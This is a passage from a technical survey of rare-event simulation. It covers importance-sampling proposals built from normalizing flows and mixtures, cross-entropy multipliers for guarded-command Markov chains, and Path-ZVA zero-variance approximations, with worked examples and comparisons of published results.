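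For other systems, the condition is false. Suppose a machine has 100 independent parts and fails if any one of 100 standard normal inputs exceeds 6. Each failure typically involves a single input, and every input is equally likely to be the cause. H then has 100 equal eigenvalues, so a few directions can't be enough. A proposal that changes only five inputs would in practice find 5% of the failure probability. A mixture of 100 tilts, one for each input, would work well, but the analyst has to know that the parts fail separately.

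The test can also give a false pass, because it uses only failures that the proposal has already reached. In Owen's example, there are two equally likely ways to fail, and the cross-entropy method found only one. All the gradients in that region point along the same axis, so H would have only one nonzero eigenvalue. The problem would then seem ideal for reduction to one direction, even though the estimate is half the true value.

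## Normalizing flows and other neural proposals

Reducing the number of directions doesn't help if the failure region has an awkward shape in the directions that remain. Covering a ring or a curved strip can take many normal components, and the analyst has to choose how many to use and fit them all. A neural network can represent such shapes more directly. Many neural proposals are normalizing flows, which turn draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one and give the exact density of each draw.

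### How a normalizing flow works

A flow draws z from a simple base density q₀, usually a standard normal, and passes it through an invertible network T to get the run x = T(z). Where T stretches space, the same probability covers a larger volume, so the density falls by the stretching factor. The change-of-variables formula expresses this for any number of inputs:

log q(x) = log q₀(z) − log |det J(z)|

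J is the matrix of partial derivatives of T, and |det J| is the factor by which T scales volume near z. For example, the map x = 5 + 0.2z has a factor of 0.2, so the density at x is five times the density at z.

For a general network with d inputs, the determinant takes about d³ operations, and the inverse may have no formula. RealNVP, a common design from 2016, avoids both problems. Each of its layers splits the inputs into two halves, a and b, and changes only one of them:

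x_a = z_a

x_b = z_b exp(s(z_a)) + t(z_a)

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks. To invert the layer, the program computes s and t from the unchanged half, then subtracts t from the changed half and divides by exp(s), so it never has to invert either network. The next layer changes the other half. The log of each layer's stretching factor is the sum of the outputs of s, and these logs add up over the layers.

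Importance sampling requires drawing samples from the proposal q and evaluating its density to compute the weights f(x)/q(x). The review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) recommends flows as proposals because many of them make both operations tractable.

A normalizing flow is a continuous map, so it can't split a connected region into separate pieces. If the base is a single normal distribution, a thin band of probability always connects two separate failure regions, and runs sampled from that band are wasted because they don't produce failures. A mixture of normals as the base makes separate regions easier to represent.

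### Models that sample well but have no tractable density

A variational autoencoder draws a hidden vector z from a simple density π(z), then draws the run from a distribution q(x|z) computed by a network called the decoder. A second network, the encoder, gives a distribution e(z|x) over the hidden vectors that might have produced x. To train the model on weighted failing runs, the analyst maximises

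Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) [E log q(xᵢ|z) − D(e(z|xᵢ)‖π(z))]

where the expectation is over z drawn from the encoder. The bracket is never larger than log q(xᵢ), so this is a lower bound on the cross-entropy objective.

The density of x is an integral over every possible z, which usually has no formula. Averaging q(x|z) over random draws of z gives an unbiased estimate of q(x), but q(x) is in the denominator of the weight, so the weight would be biased. The analyst can avoid this by treating the pair (z, x) as the run and using the weight

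f(x) e(z|x) / [π(z) q(x|z)]

The weight of a failing run, averaged over both z and x, gives exactly p because e(z|x) integrates to 1 over z. This holds even if the encoder is inaccurate, although inaccuracy adds variance.

Diffusion models have the same difficulty. They learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to examples, and generate a run by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small random steps. The same trick works if the analyst treats the whole chain of steps as the run. The weight is then f(x) times the densities of the noising steps, divided by the product of the densities of the starting noise and the denoising steps. But errors multiply along the chain. If each of 50 steps independently raises the relative second moment m₂ by 10%, m₂ grows by a factor of 117 overall.

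Many diffusion models also have a deterministic version that turns noise into a run by solving a differential equation. This is a continuous-time flow, so the run's density is well defined, but computing it requires the trace of a Jacobian at every step. A random estimate of the trace is faster, but its noise biases the weights. A simpler option is to fit a tractable density, such as a mixture or a flow, to the diffusion model's output and use that density as the proposal. A user who only wants examples of failures can use the diffusion model directly.

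### Three training objectives

Let q_θ be the proposal, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The forward divergence leads to weighted maximum likelihood, as in the cross-entropy method, but a network has no closed-form solution, so training takes many small gradient steps. With runs from a fixed earlier proposal and weights w computed from it, the gradient of the loss is

−E[I(x) w(x) ∇log q_θ(x)]

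This requires failing runs but no derivatives of the score.

For the reverse divergence, methods replace the indicator I with a smooth function h(x) that is positive everywhere, so that safe runs don't make it infinite. The loss is then an average over the proposal's own runs:

E[log q_θ(x) − log f(x) − log h(x)]

There are two ways to estimate its gradient. One writes x as T(z) and differentiates through the network and the score, which requires the derivatives of the score. The other uses

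E[(log q_θ(x) − log f(x) − log h(x) − b) ∇log q_θ(x)]

where b is a constant that reduces the noise. This version needs only the value of the score, but its estimates are usually noisier.

The third option is to minimise the second moment of the weighted runs directly, which is equivalent to minimising the χ² divergence. Its gradient is

−E[I(x) w(x)² ∇log q_θ(x)]

with runs and weights from q_θ itself. It looks like the forward gradient with squared weights, and the squares make it much noisier. Suppose that the proposal's means are off by a combined distance of 1.5 in some irrelevant standard normal inputs. Estimating the gradient for the relevant inputs then takes about 9 times as many runs with the forward objective, and about 8,000 times as many with the χ² objective. A variance objective is therefore most useful for refining a proposal that is already good.

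### How the reverse divergence loses a failure region

Suppose that Z is standard normal and failure means |Z| ≥ 5, so there are two equally likely failure regions. We can soften the boundary by giving a safe run the factor h(z) = exp(−10(5 − |z|)). Here are the two divergences for two normal proposals:

| Proposal | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 25.1 | 2.3 | 15.2 |
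| Mean 5, variance 0.056 | 446 | 0.73 |

The forward divergence is lower for the wide proposal, which covers both regions but wastes about two thirds of its runs in the safe middle. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow proposal, which misses one region and would typically give an estimate of about half the true p. The missing region accounts for log 2, or 0.69, of the narrow proposal's reverse divergence of 0.73, and its imperfect shape accounts for only 0.04.

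A flow is flexible enough to cover both regions, which would lower the reverse divergence almost to zero. But training has to estimate the gradient from the flow's own runs, and if none of them reaches the lower region, the gradient won't move the flow toward it. Xu's networks lost six of eight clumps this way.

The forward divergence can also fail if the training runs come from the flow itself. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* that it performed much worse than the reverse divergence. They explain that a flow can move to places where the target density is almost zero. All the weights in the sample are then close to zero, and so is the estimated loss, even though the true divergence is very large. The cross-entropy method avoids this problem by keeping the runs and their weights fixed during each fit. The paper's result is therefore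 stronger evidence against this way of estimating the forward divergence than against the divergence itself.

### A mixture of flows that repel each other

A recent method, FAMIS, combines both divergences. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, use several normal base distributions that all pass through the same RealNVP network. The network captures the overall shape of the failure region, and the separate bases are meant to cover its different parts. In most of the tests, each training round does the following:

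1. Draw 100 runs, most from the current mixture and the rest from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and compute their scores.
2. Weight each run by the softened target divided by the density of the distribution that produced it.
3. Set each component's share of the mixture to the weighted share of the runs that it accounts for.
4. Take a gradient step on a blend of the two divergences, with a bonus for components that differ from the mixture as a whole.

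The bonus pushes the base distributions apart so that they don't all settle on the same region. The target starts almost flat, with a lenient threshold, and sharpens over the rounds. The forward divergence falls from half of the blend to a tenth. The runs are fixed before the gradient step, so the method needs no derivatives of the score. After 700 rounds, the program draws 2,000 fresh runs for the estimate, for a total of 72,000 model runs.

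The largest test has 100 to 300 standard normal inputs and a failure probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Over 100 repetitions, the average estimates were within about 3% of the reference. Individual estimates varied by 6% with 100 inputs, 10% with 200 and 13% with 300, compared with 23–25% for subset simulation.

Helal and Elvira also compared FAMIS with REIN (Dasgupta and Johnson, 2024), which trains a flow towards the zero-variance distribution. On the same test, REIN's estimates varied by 12–16%.

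REIN did much worse on a funnel-shaped nominal distribution, where one input controls the spread of all the others. With 51 inputs, its average estimate was 78% too low even with 305,000 model runs, while the average FAMIS estimate was within 1% of the reference. The published spreads for REIN in this test are inconsistent with its published logarithmic errors, so only the averages are informative. Helal and Elvira ran REIN themselves with its recommended settings, but its developers might have tuned it differently.

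### Training through nested thresholds

NOFIS, the method of Gao and colleagues, trains a flow using only the reverse divergence. It starts with an easier problem, which is meant to keep all the failure regions in the proposal. The user chooses a series of thresholds, each making failure about ten times rarer than the last. The program trains eight layers of the flow for the first threshold. For each later threshold, it freezes the existing layers and trains eight new ones. Each new stage therefore starts from a proposal that already produces many runs near the new failure region.

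One test defines failure as landing in either of two discs of radius 1, centred at (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8). In a demonstration with a large budget, the first threshold enlarged the discs to a radius of 5.2, so they almost reached the origin. The discs then shrank in stages, and the flow followed both outwards.

The next table shows results with limited budgets, averaged over 20 runs of each method (four for the image classifier). We converted the published logarithmic errors into the factor by which a typical estimate was wrong.

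| Test | Inputs | p | Model runs (NOFIS) | Error factor (NOFIS) | Error factor (subset simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 32,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| All inputs above 1.8 | 6 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 197,500 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Charge pump circuit | 16 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 35,000 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Levy function | 20 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 48,200 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Image classifier with noisy parameters | 62 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

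Subset simulation used slightly more model runs in every case. NOFIS usually gives the right order of magnitude, but its estimates for the last two problems are rough.

The run counts may also understate the computation required. NOFIS differentiates its loss through the score, but Gao and colleagues count one model run per sample and nothing for derivatives. A circuit simulator that returns only the score would need extra runs to obtain its derivatives. The user also has to set the thresholds by hand, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation.

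### When simpler proposals do as well

Several of these test problems have structure that older methods can exploit. In the two-disc problem, for example, the design points are easy to calculate, and we find that an equal mixture of two unit-variance normals centred on them has m₂ ≈ 12. With 32,000 runs, the mixture's relative error would be about 2%, compared with roughly 30% for NOFIS. With 72,000 runs, it would be 1.2%, close to the 1.0% to 1.4% that FAMIS achieved with the same number.

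The six-input problem has a single failure corner, and one tilt towards it would give a relative error of about 7% with 197,500 runs. NOFIS was typically off by about 20%. The adaptive Gaussian mixture that Gao and colleagues used for comparison was off by six orders of magnitude, which suggests it was a weak baseline.

The test with 100 to 300 inputs is also easier than its dimension suggests. A run fails if the scaled sum of the inputs exceeds 4 plus three penalty terms, which involve only nine of the inputs. We calculate that shifting the mean by 4 units in the direction of the sum gives a relative error of 6–7% with 72,000 runs, whatever the dimension. This tilt needs no training, because the gradient of the score at the origin already points in the right direction. FAMIS matches the tilt's error only with 100 inputs.

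But FAMIS uses 70,000 of its 72,000 runs for training. With 100 inputs, the trained proposal would need about 72,000 final runs to bring the relative error down to 1%, or 142,000 runs including training. The tilt would need about three million. A flow is therefore the better choice if the user needs high precision or will use the same proposal many times.

Lorek and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they first fit a constrained Gaussian mixture and then use it as the base of a flow. The table gives the spread of estimates from 100,000 runs, using the better of their two training objectives in each case.

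| Test | Inputs | Mixture | Mixture plus flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2 | 0.72% | 0.39% |
| Powell function | 40 | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Scaled sum of inputs | 100 | 0.61% | 0.54% |
| Sum of lognormal variables | 10 | 0.68% | 0.62% |

The flow almost halves the spread for the discs, which would otherwise take more than three times as many runs. It makes little difference for the two sums. On the lognormal problem, a mixture fitted by ordinary multilevel cross-entropy with the covariance limit reached 0.60%, slightly better than the flow. On the Powell function, a mixture trained in stages with the reverse divergence reached 3.2% without a flow. Lorek and colleagues proved finite variance only for the mixtures, so adding the flow loses that guarantee.

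### Unbiased estimates from a trained network

Training a network involves many arbitrary choices, but none of them biases the final estimate if the analyst freezes the network and draws fresh runs from it, provided that the proposal covers the failure region. As with the adaptive proposals described earlier, the weighted result of each fresh run then has expected value p. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues use the same argument for any proposal learned from a separate sample.

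The analyst can still introduce bias after training, for example by training five flows and reporting the one with the smallest error bar, or by drawing runs until the estimate looks stable.

A flow with a normal base satisfies the support condition automatically, but this does little to prevent it from missing a failure region, as in Owen's example with two ways to fail. In the example with |Z| ≥ 5, a run from the narrow proposal has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ of reaching the lower region, so practically every estimate is too low.

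FAMIS has safeguards against this but can still miss regions. One of its tests defines failure as |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, which gives four equally likely regions, one in each quadrant. With four components, the relative error was between 1.4% and 3.3%. With two components, it was 51% for the smallest training sample and still 38% with about 700,000 training runs. Missing two of the four regions would give an error of 50%. Helal and Elvira note that the number of components is easy to choose when the number of failure regions is known, but a user looking for unknown failures doesn't know that number.

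Like the heavy-tailed part of Safe-ICE, the Cauchy runs used for exploration during training are much less useful when there are many inputs. With 100 inputs and a scale of 1, a typical Cauchy run lies more than 100 units from the origin, while nominal runs lie about 10 units away.

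## Cross-entropy for Markov models written as guarded commands

Modellers often write a large Markov chain as a short list of guarded commands. A proposal can then multiply each command's rate by its own constant, and the cross-entropy method can choose these constants from simulated runs.

### From a few lines to a large chain

A guarded command consists of a condition (the guard), a rate and an action that changes the state. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2016), in *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking*, write a small chemical system as three commands, where each letter stands for the number of molecules of that type:

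| Reaction | Condition | Rate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B → C | A > 0 and B > 0 | A × B | remove one A and one B, add one C |
| C → D | C > 0 | C | remove one C, add one D |
| D → E | D > 0 | D | remove one D, add one E |

In each state, every enabled command (one whose condition holds) has an exponentially distributed waiting time with its own rate, and the command with the shortest time fires. The probability that a command fires next is therefore its rate divided by the total rate of all enabled commands. If the failure doesn't depend on clock time, the simulator can skip the waiting times and treat the system as a discrete-time chain.

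Jégourel and colleagues estimate that this chain has about 10¹⁵ states when it starts with 1,000 molecules each of A and B. That figure includes every combination of five numbers between 0 and 1,000, but most can't occur because A always equals B and A + C + D + E stays at 1,000. We count about 1.7 × 10⁸ reachable states. Adding three more decay reactions of the same kind would take the reachable number past 10¹⁵, so the length of a model's text is a poor guide to how many states it has.

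### One multiplier per command

In 2005, Ad Ridder applied cross-entropy to reliability models by fitting a separate probability for each transition. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards instead gave each command k a positive multiplier λₖ, which applies in every state where the command is enabled. Researchers in chemical simulation already used one multiplier per reaction.

Let Kₖ(s) be the nominal rate of command k in state s, or zero if its condition is false, and let

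R(s; λ) = Σ λⱼKⱼ(s)

be the total rate after multiplication. The proposal fires command k in state s with probability λₖKₖ(s)/R(s; λ), and the probability of a run is the product of these terms over its steps. The nominal model has all multipliers equal to 1. If command k fires uₖ times in a run, the weight is

w = ∏ₖ λₖ^(−uₖ) × ∏ₛ R(s; λ)/R(s; 1)

where the second product covers the states in which the run took a step. The simulator can update this weight as it goes, using only the current state.

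The cross-entropy fit maximises the weighted log-probability of the failing runs. Leaving out terms that don't depend on λ, this is

Σ w [Σₖ uₖ log λₖ − Σₛ log R(s; λ)]

where the outer sum covers the failing runs, and their weights come from the proposal that produced them. Setting the derivative with respect to λₖ to zero gives

λₖ = Σ w uₖ / Σ w Σₛ [Kₖ(s)/R(s; λ)]

At the optimum, each command therefore fires as often in the weighted failing runs as expected under the proposal, given the states those runs visited. Because λ appears on both sides of the formula, Jégourel and colleagues insert the current multipliers on the right, compute new ones on the left, draw new runs and repeat.

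A closed formula exists if the proposal also changes the waiting times. *Data-Driven Method for Efficient Characterization of Rare Event Probabilities in Biochemical Systems* (Roh, 2018) describes such a method, published by Daigle and colleagues in 2011. The formula's denominator is the total of Kₖ(s) times the simulated waiting time in each state, so it doesn't involve the new multipliers. The method suits failures with a deadline, but for failures without one, the waiting times only add noise to the weights.

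### What the theorem covers

Jégourel and colleagues prove that any solution of the equation is almost surely a maximum, and that it is unique up to scale, since doubling every multiplier leaves the proposal unchanged. The reason is easier to see with λₖ = exp(θₖ). The objective is then concave in θ, so it has no inferior local maxima where an optimiser could get stuck. (If two groups of commands are never enabled together, each group can be rescaled separately, but this doesn't change the proposal either.)

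They show that if the iteration converges, it converges to the optimum, but they do not prove that it converges. Legay and colleagues later describe it as convergent, also without proof. A short argument gives a weaker result, that the update never makes the objective worse for a fixed set of runs. The logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so replacing log R(s; λ) by its tangent at the current multipliers gives a lower bound on the objective that equals the objective at the current point. The update maximises this bound exactly, so the objective cannot decrease. With exact averages, the forward divergence therefore never rises from one round to the next, but with 1,000 fresh runs per round, sampling noise can still push it up.

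### The climbing walk again

The earlier random walk needs two commands, "up" with rate 0.1 and "down" with rate 0.9. The walk starts at 1 and fails if it reaches 10 before 0. Both commands are enabled in every state where the walk can move, so the total rate cancels, and the optimal probability of "up" is the fraction of steps in failing runs that are "up".

A failing run takes 10.94 steps on average under the nominal model, of which 9.97 go up and 0.97 go down. The optimal probability of stepping up is therefore 9.97/10.94 ≈ 0.911. This is slightly above the 0.9 that large-deviations theory gives by swapping the two probabilities, because a failing run can never step down from 1. The difference hardly affects the estimate, since the relative variance of one run is 0.125 with either value. With exact averages, the update reaches 0.911 in one round.

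Setting the probability of "up" to 0.99 would raise the share of runs that reach 10 to 99%, from 90% at the optimum. But each extra pair of up and down steps would multiply the weight by 9.1, and we calculate that the variance would be infinite.

In the chemical experiment, the number of runs that reached the target fell during some of the fitting even as the proposal improved. This happened because the fit favors proposals that generate failing runs in their nominal proportions, and a random set of starting multipliers may produce many runs that reach the target by routes that are unlikely under the nominal model.

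### Two experiments

Jégourel and colleagues estimated the probability that C ever reaches a level between 970 and 995 in the chemical system, and the probability that D reaches a level between 460 and 485. They used 20 rounds of 1,000 runs for each. Their proposal had only three adjustable parameters, and the smallest estimates were about 10⁻²⁸.

For D ≥ 470, Legay and colleagues report a variance about 10⁷ times lower than that of plain simulation. They inferred this by comparing the sample variance with the estimate of p, since plain simulation has a variance of about p per run. They call the model intractable for numerical analysis and say they checked the estimates with independent simulations. However, the level of C depends only on the first two reactions, so an exact calculation for C would involve about 500,000 states. An exact calculation for D would take one pass through the 1.7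 × 10⁸ reachable states, because no reaction returns the system to an earlier state.

The second experiment does compare the estimates with an exact value. The system has six types of component, with 5, 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5 components, and fails if all components of any one type are down before the system returns to full working order. The model has twelve commands, one for breakdowns and one for repairs of each type, which generate 40,320 states. With 10,000 runs per round, the estimates after the first two rounds averaged 1.7% below the exact value. The sample variance suggested a variance reduction by a factor of more than 10⁵.

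This is good evidence that the method works when one way of failing dominates. From the published rates, we calculate that type 4, which has only three components, accounts for more than 99% of the failure probability. A proposal under which the components of any other type never all failed would therefore also have passed the check.

### Getting the first failing runs

The update needs failing runs, and the nominal model may produce none. The 2012 algorithm draws random multipliers, simulates 1,000 runs, and repeats with new multipliers until at least one run fails. This never took more than ten attempts in the chemical experiments. Jégourel and colleagues note in their slides that good parameters aren't necessarily rare when the property is rare. Other options are to reuse multipliers from a similar model or to raise those of commands with small rates. Raising them can fail if the property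 is rare for another reason, such as requiring common events in an unusual order.

Legay and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly among the enabled transitions. In the walk, this makes "up" and "down" equally likely, so one run in ten reaches the target, and 1,000 runs give about 100 failures to use in the fit.

One can also approach the failure through intermediate thresholds, as the standard cross-entropy method does. Roh warns that this may converge slowly or never when molecule counts are high, because the runs are then so alike that even the best tenth are close to average. His method detects such stalls and extrapolates the multipliers from earlier rounds. He still recommends limiting the number of rounds, and uses 20.

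Smoothing matters here too, because the first batch with any failures may contain only one or two. If a command is missing from the failing runs, Jégourel and colleagues halve its multiplier instead of setting it to zero. In the repair model, the repair commands for types 1 and 2 disappeared early and those for types 3 and 5 after 12 rounds, while those for types 4 and 6 kept stable positive multipliers. Halving gives a missing command more time to appear, but after 20 rounds without appearing, its multiplier is about a million times smaller. If another way of failing depends on that command, the proposal will almost never sample it.

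### The same chain in different words

A modeller can often write the same chain with more or fewer commands, and the choice affects the proposal. In a smaller repair model with 125 states and an exact failure probability of 1.177 × 10⁻⁷, Jégourel and colleagues compared two versions:

| Commands | Estimate | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.170 × 10⁻⁷ | ± 0.10 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 0.981 × 10⁻⁷ | ± 0.25 × 10⁻⁷ |

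Both intervals contain the exact value, but the second is 2.5 times as wide. Assuming both versions used the same number of runs, the six-command version would need about six times as many to match the other's precision.

The effect can be much larger. If we split the "up" command of the walk in two, one for state 1 and one for the other states, the chain stays the same. But the proposal can now make "up" certain in state 1, so that every run succeeds, and the optimal probability of "up" elsewhere is 0.901. The relative variance of one run falls by a factor of roughly 100, from 0.125 to about 0.0012.

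The update approaches this optimum slowly because the best multiplier for the new command is infinite. We calculate that after 20 rounds of updates from the nominal rates, a run in state 1 still steps down with about 3% probability.

Jégourel and colleagues acknowledged that modellers usually write commands to be compact, not to suit importance sampling, and hoped to develop hints for writing better ones. Splitting every command by state would give each transition its own multiplier again. They cite Ridder's proof of convergence to the zero-variance distribution for that case, but the repair model would then need up to 400,000 multipliers instead of 12.

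### Proposals that the multipliers can't express

A command's multiplier is the same in every state where the command is enabled, so it can't depend on which components are already down. Suppose a system has ten identical pairs of components and fails if both components of any pair are down. Breakdowns are very rare and repairs are fast. In nearly every system failure, one component breaks down and its partner breaks down before the first is repaired.

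With one breakdown command per pair, symmetry makes the ten optimal multipliers equal, so after the first breakdown the partner is as likely to break down next as each of the other 18 working components. Even with repairs switched off, only one run in 19 goes straight to failure, so the relative second moment m₂ is about 19 and a relative error of 10% takes about 1,800 runs. Splitting each breakdown command by whether the partner is down would bring m₂ close to 1. The two queues in a row have a similar problem, because a good proposal must change its rates when the second queue is empty.

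In this example, the modeller can see which conditions to add. Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis*, write that the success of cross-entropy for complex industrial systems depends on a good family of approximations to the probability of failure from each state. Chennetier (2022), in *Adaptive importance sampling for reliability assessment of an industrial system*, builds such a family from the system's minimal path sets, the smallest sets of components that keep it working. The approximate probability of failure rises with the number of these sets that contain a broken component, so the proposal depends on the state but has few parameters. This approach requires a diagram of how the components support each other, which a general program doesn't provide.

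*Command-based importance sampling for statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2016), the journal version of the work, links the existence of an optimal proposal to the logical property and shows how the multipliers affect this link. For example, if the property requires the walk to reach 10 within 30 steps, the ideal probability of "up" depends on the number of steps left as well as the position, so no proposal based only on the position can be ideal. The paper also adds simple algorithms for creating the initial distribution.

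### How far to trust the error bar

In the chemical experiment, the first set of multipliers gave a very low sample variance that later rounds showed to be wrong. Jégourel and colleagues warn that the sample variance may be a very poor estimate of the true variance. The 2016 version still treats error bounds as an open problem and proposes using the optimised distribution to infer "qualitative confidence". Barbot and colleagues can guarantee an interval, but only for a restricted class of models and properties.

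The uniqueness theorem suggests a test that takes little computation. An analyst can repeat the whole search from several random sets of multipliers and compare the results after rescaling. With enough runs, the results should agree wherever the multipliers affect the proposal. If they don't, at least one search has not converged or has missed failures that another found. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every search may have started from the same easily found way of failing.

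## Approximating the zero-variance Markov chain, and intervals with a guarantee

A command's multiplier is the same wherever the command is enabled, but the ideal proposal for a Markov chain changes with the state. Let μ(s) be the probability that a run from state s fails before it ends safely. It equals 1 in a failed state, 0 in a safe final state and p in the initial state s₀. The zero-variance chain moves from s to s′ with probability

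P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) μ(s′)/μ(s)

This is the nominal probability multiplied by the failure probability from the next state and divided by the failure probability from the current one. The new probabilities sum to 1 because μ(s) is the nominal average of μ(s′) over the next step. Each step multiplies the weight by μ(s)/μ(s′). Over a run, the intermediate values of μ cancel, leaving μ(s₀) divided by 1, so every run has weight p.

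The climbing walk steps up with probability 0.1 and fails if it reaches 10 before 0, so μ(k) = (9ᵏ − 1)/(9¹⁰ − 1). The ideal probability of stepping up is 1 in state 1, 0.91 in state 2 and 0.901 in state 3, and it approaches 0.9 in higher states.

### Using an approximate failure probability

An analyst who knew μ in every state would have no reason to simulate. The practical idea is to replace μ with an approximation v and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

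P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) v(s′) / Σ P(s, t) v(t)

where the sum covers all possible next states t. To see how errors in v affect the weights, define

h(s) = Σ P(s, t) v(t) / v(s)

If v is 1 in failed states, the weight of a failing run is v(s₀) times the product of h(s) over the states from which it took a step. So the proposal is good if h(s) is close to 1 in the states that failing runs visit. But small errors multiply over the steps of a long run, just as they do over many inputs.

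Some methods estimate v in every state by simulation and improve the estimates round by round. Barbot (2014), in *Accélération pour le Model Checking Statistique*, reports that such estimates can converge to μ exponentially fast under certain conditions. A huge chain has too many states to store a value for each. The alternative is to compute v from a small part of the chain or a simplified version of it.

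### Path-ZVA: the shortest routes to failure

Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, compute v from the most probable routes to failure. Their method is designed for systems whose components rarely break down and are quick to repair. Each transition has an order of rarity r, which means that its probability shrinks like εʳ as ε goes to zero. Repairs usually have order 0, breakdowns order 1 and exceptionally rare breakdowns order 2. The order of a path is the sum of the orders of its steps. Let d be the lowest order of any path from the initial state to failure. The method has four steps:

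1. Search forward from the initial state, always extending the path of lowest order, until the search has found failure and every other state it can reach with order d or less. These states form the relevant set, and the states one step outside it form the border.
2. Remove any loops of order 0, which a run could go round many times.
3. Search backwards from failure. For each relevant state, compute the lowest order of any path to failure and the total probability of the paths with that order, called the dominant paths. Treat border states as if they led straight to failure.
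4. Simulate with a v based on one of these two quantities. If a run leaves the relevant set, use the nominal probabilities until it ends.

The simpler choice is v(s) = εᵏ, where k is the lowest order from state s, and it gives bounded relative error. Setting v(s) to the total probability of the dominant paths from s gives vanishing relative error. Both proofs require the states and transitions to stay the same as ε shrinks, each transition probability to behave like a fixed power of ε, and the relevant set and border to be finite.

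The proofs work because a failing run that stays in the relevant set has a weight of the same order as p. If a run leaves the set, its weight is already of that order when it leaves, and the remaining steps don't change the weight.

The backward search also gives the exact total probability of the dominant paths, so the simulation need only estimate the contribution of the others. In one test, this reduced the margin of error from 0.0060% to 0.0001%. But if every run follows a dominant path, the sample provides no error estimate.

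### Comparison with balanced failure biasing

Failure biasing, which dates from 1984, makes breakdowns more likely. When breakdowns and repairs are both possible, the standard balanced version gives each group a total probability of one half, shared equally among its transitions. The method requires no search, and its relative error is bounded if the system has no loops of order 0.

Reijsbergen and colleagues tested both methods on a system with two types of component, four of each, which fails when all four of either type are down. With p ≈ 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 runs, the 95% margin was 1.5% for balanced failure biasing and at most 0.04% for Path-ZVA. Balanced failure biasing would need more than a thousand times as many runs to match Path-ZVA's margin.

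Loops can make balanced failure biasing misleading as well as inefficient. In another test, the system fails if both type-2 components are down, and the repair crew for type 1 waits until two type-1 components have broken down. While one type-1 component is down, a type-2 component can break down and be repaired repeatedly. Half of the failure probability comes from runs that enter this loop, and they go round it about 50 times on average before the system fails.

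Balanced failure biasing lowers the probability of each round of the loop from its nominal value of about 0.98 to 1/4, so a run with ten rounds appears less than once in a million runs. Each round also multiplies the weight by almost four, and we calculate that the variance is infinite. With 10,000 runs at ε = 10⁻⁷, the estimate was 42% too low, but the reported margin was only 7%.

Path-ZVA gave the correct value to four digits. It solves a small set of linear equations to find where runs eventually leave the loop, then replaces the loop with direct transitions to those exits. This leaves p unchanged. A modified form of failure biasing, which uses a weaker bias after high-probability transitions, also did better in this test, but its estimate was up to 137 times too low in a model where leaving the loop was rare.

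The next table shows results for a fault-tolerant database with about 15 billion states. Each method estimated the long-run fraction of time that the system is down, using about two minutes of simulation.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.827 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1% | 32 million |
| Balanced failure biasing | 1.931 × 10⁻⁸ | 14.9% | 27,000 |
| Path-ZVA, dominant paths | 1.829 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.19% | 2.7 million |

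Balanced failure biasing did worse than plain simulation because its runs were much longer. Path-ZVA's searches took about five seconds. Reijsbergen and colleagues report that the relevant set for this system has only 87 states, with a border of 1,060 states.

On a control system with 1.9 × 10¹² states, Path-ZVA's searches took about eight minutes. Its margin was 0.38%, compared with 0.15% for an older method by Juan Carrasco that also uses the distance to failure, but Carrasco's results come from a longer simulation on different hardware. His method also can't handle loops of order 0.

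Simulation isn't always necessary for such systems. In a smaller database model, the numerical model checker PRISM typically found the exact answer within a second for three of four repair strategies. For the fourth, first come first served, the model must also record the order in which components failed, which increases the number of states from 422,000 to 2.1 billion. Path-ZVA handled this version after about 40 seconds of searching.

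### Why redundancy makes the search harder

Path-ZVA works much better for systems that are reliable because their parts seldom break than for systems that are reliable because they have many spares. Suppose that a system has 20 different components. If it fails when two are down, the search has to cover 21 working states. If it fails when ten are down, the search has to cover 431,910 working states, which takes about as much work as an exact calculation.

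Redundant systems also tend to have a larger ε, because their designers can tolerate less reliable parts. The dominant paths may then contribute only a small share of p. For example, a system with ε = 0.1 might have one path to failure of order 4 and 50 paths of order 5. Each of the 50 is about a tenth as probable as the shortest path, but together they are about five times as probable. An approximation based on the shortest path alone would steer the simulation away from the paths that contribute most of p.

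The analyst has to choose ε, because a real model has fixed rates and no rarity parameter. In the method of Reijsbergen and colleagues, the program then assigns each transition the smallest order that leaves a remaining factor above ε. An ε just below 1 makes the method concentrate on the single most probable path. A very small ε gives every transition order 0, which makes the whole model one large loop that the program tries to solve exactly. Besides ε, the analyst supplies only functions that identify failed and safe final states and list the possible next states with their probabilities. The program generates states as it needs them.

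### A smaller chain that gives an upper bound

The error bars from Path-ZVA still rely on a normal approximation. Barbot and colleagues choose v in a way that allows an exact interval. The analyst designs a smaller chain and a function f that maps each state of the original chain to a state of the smaller one. A numerical solver computes the failure probability μ•(u) from every state u of the smaller chain. The approximation is then v(s) = μ•(f(s)), and it has to satisfy

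Σ P(s, s′) μ•(f(s′)) ≤ μ•(f(s)) for every state s

In other words, h(s) can't exceed 1. The simulator multiplies each P(s, s′) by v(s′)/v(s). The products sum to h(s), and instead of rescaling them to sum to 1, the simulator ends the run safely with the remaining probability, 1 − h(s).

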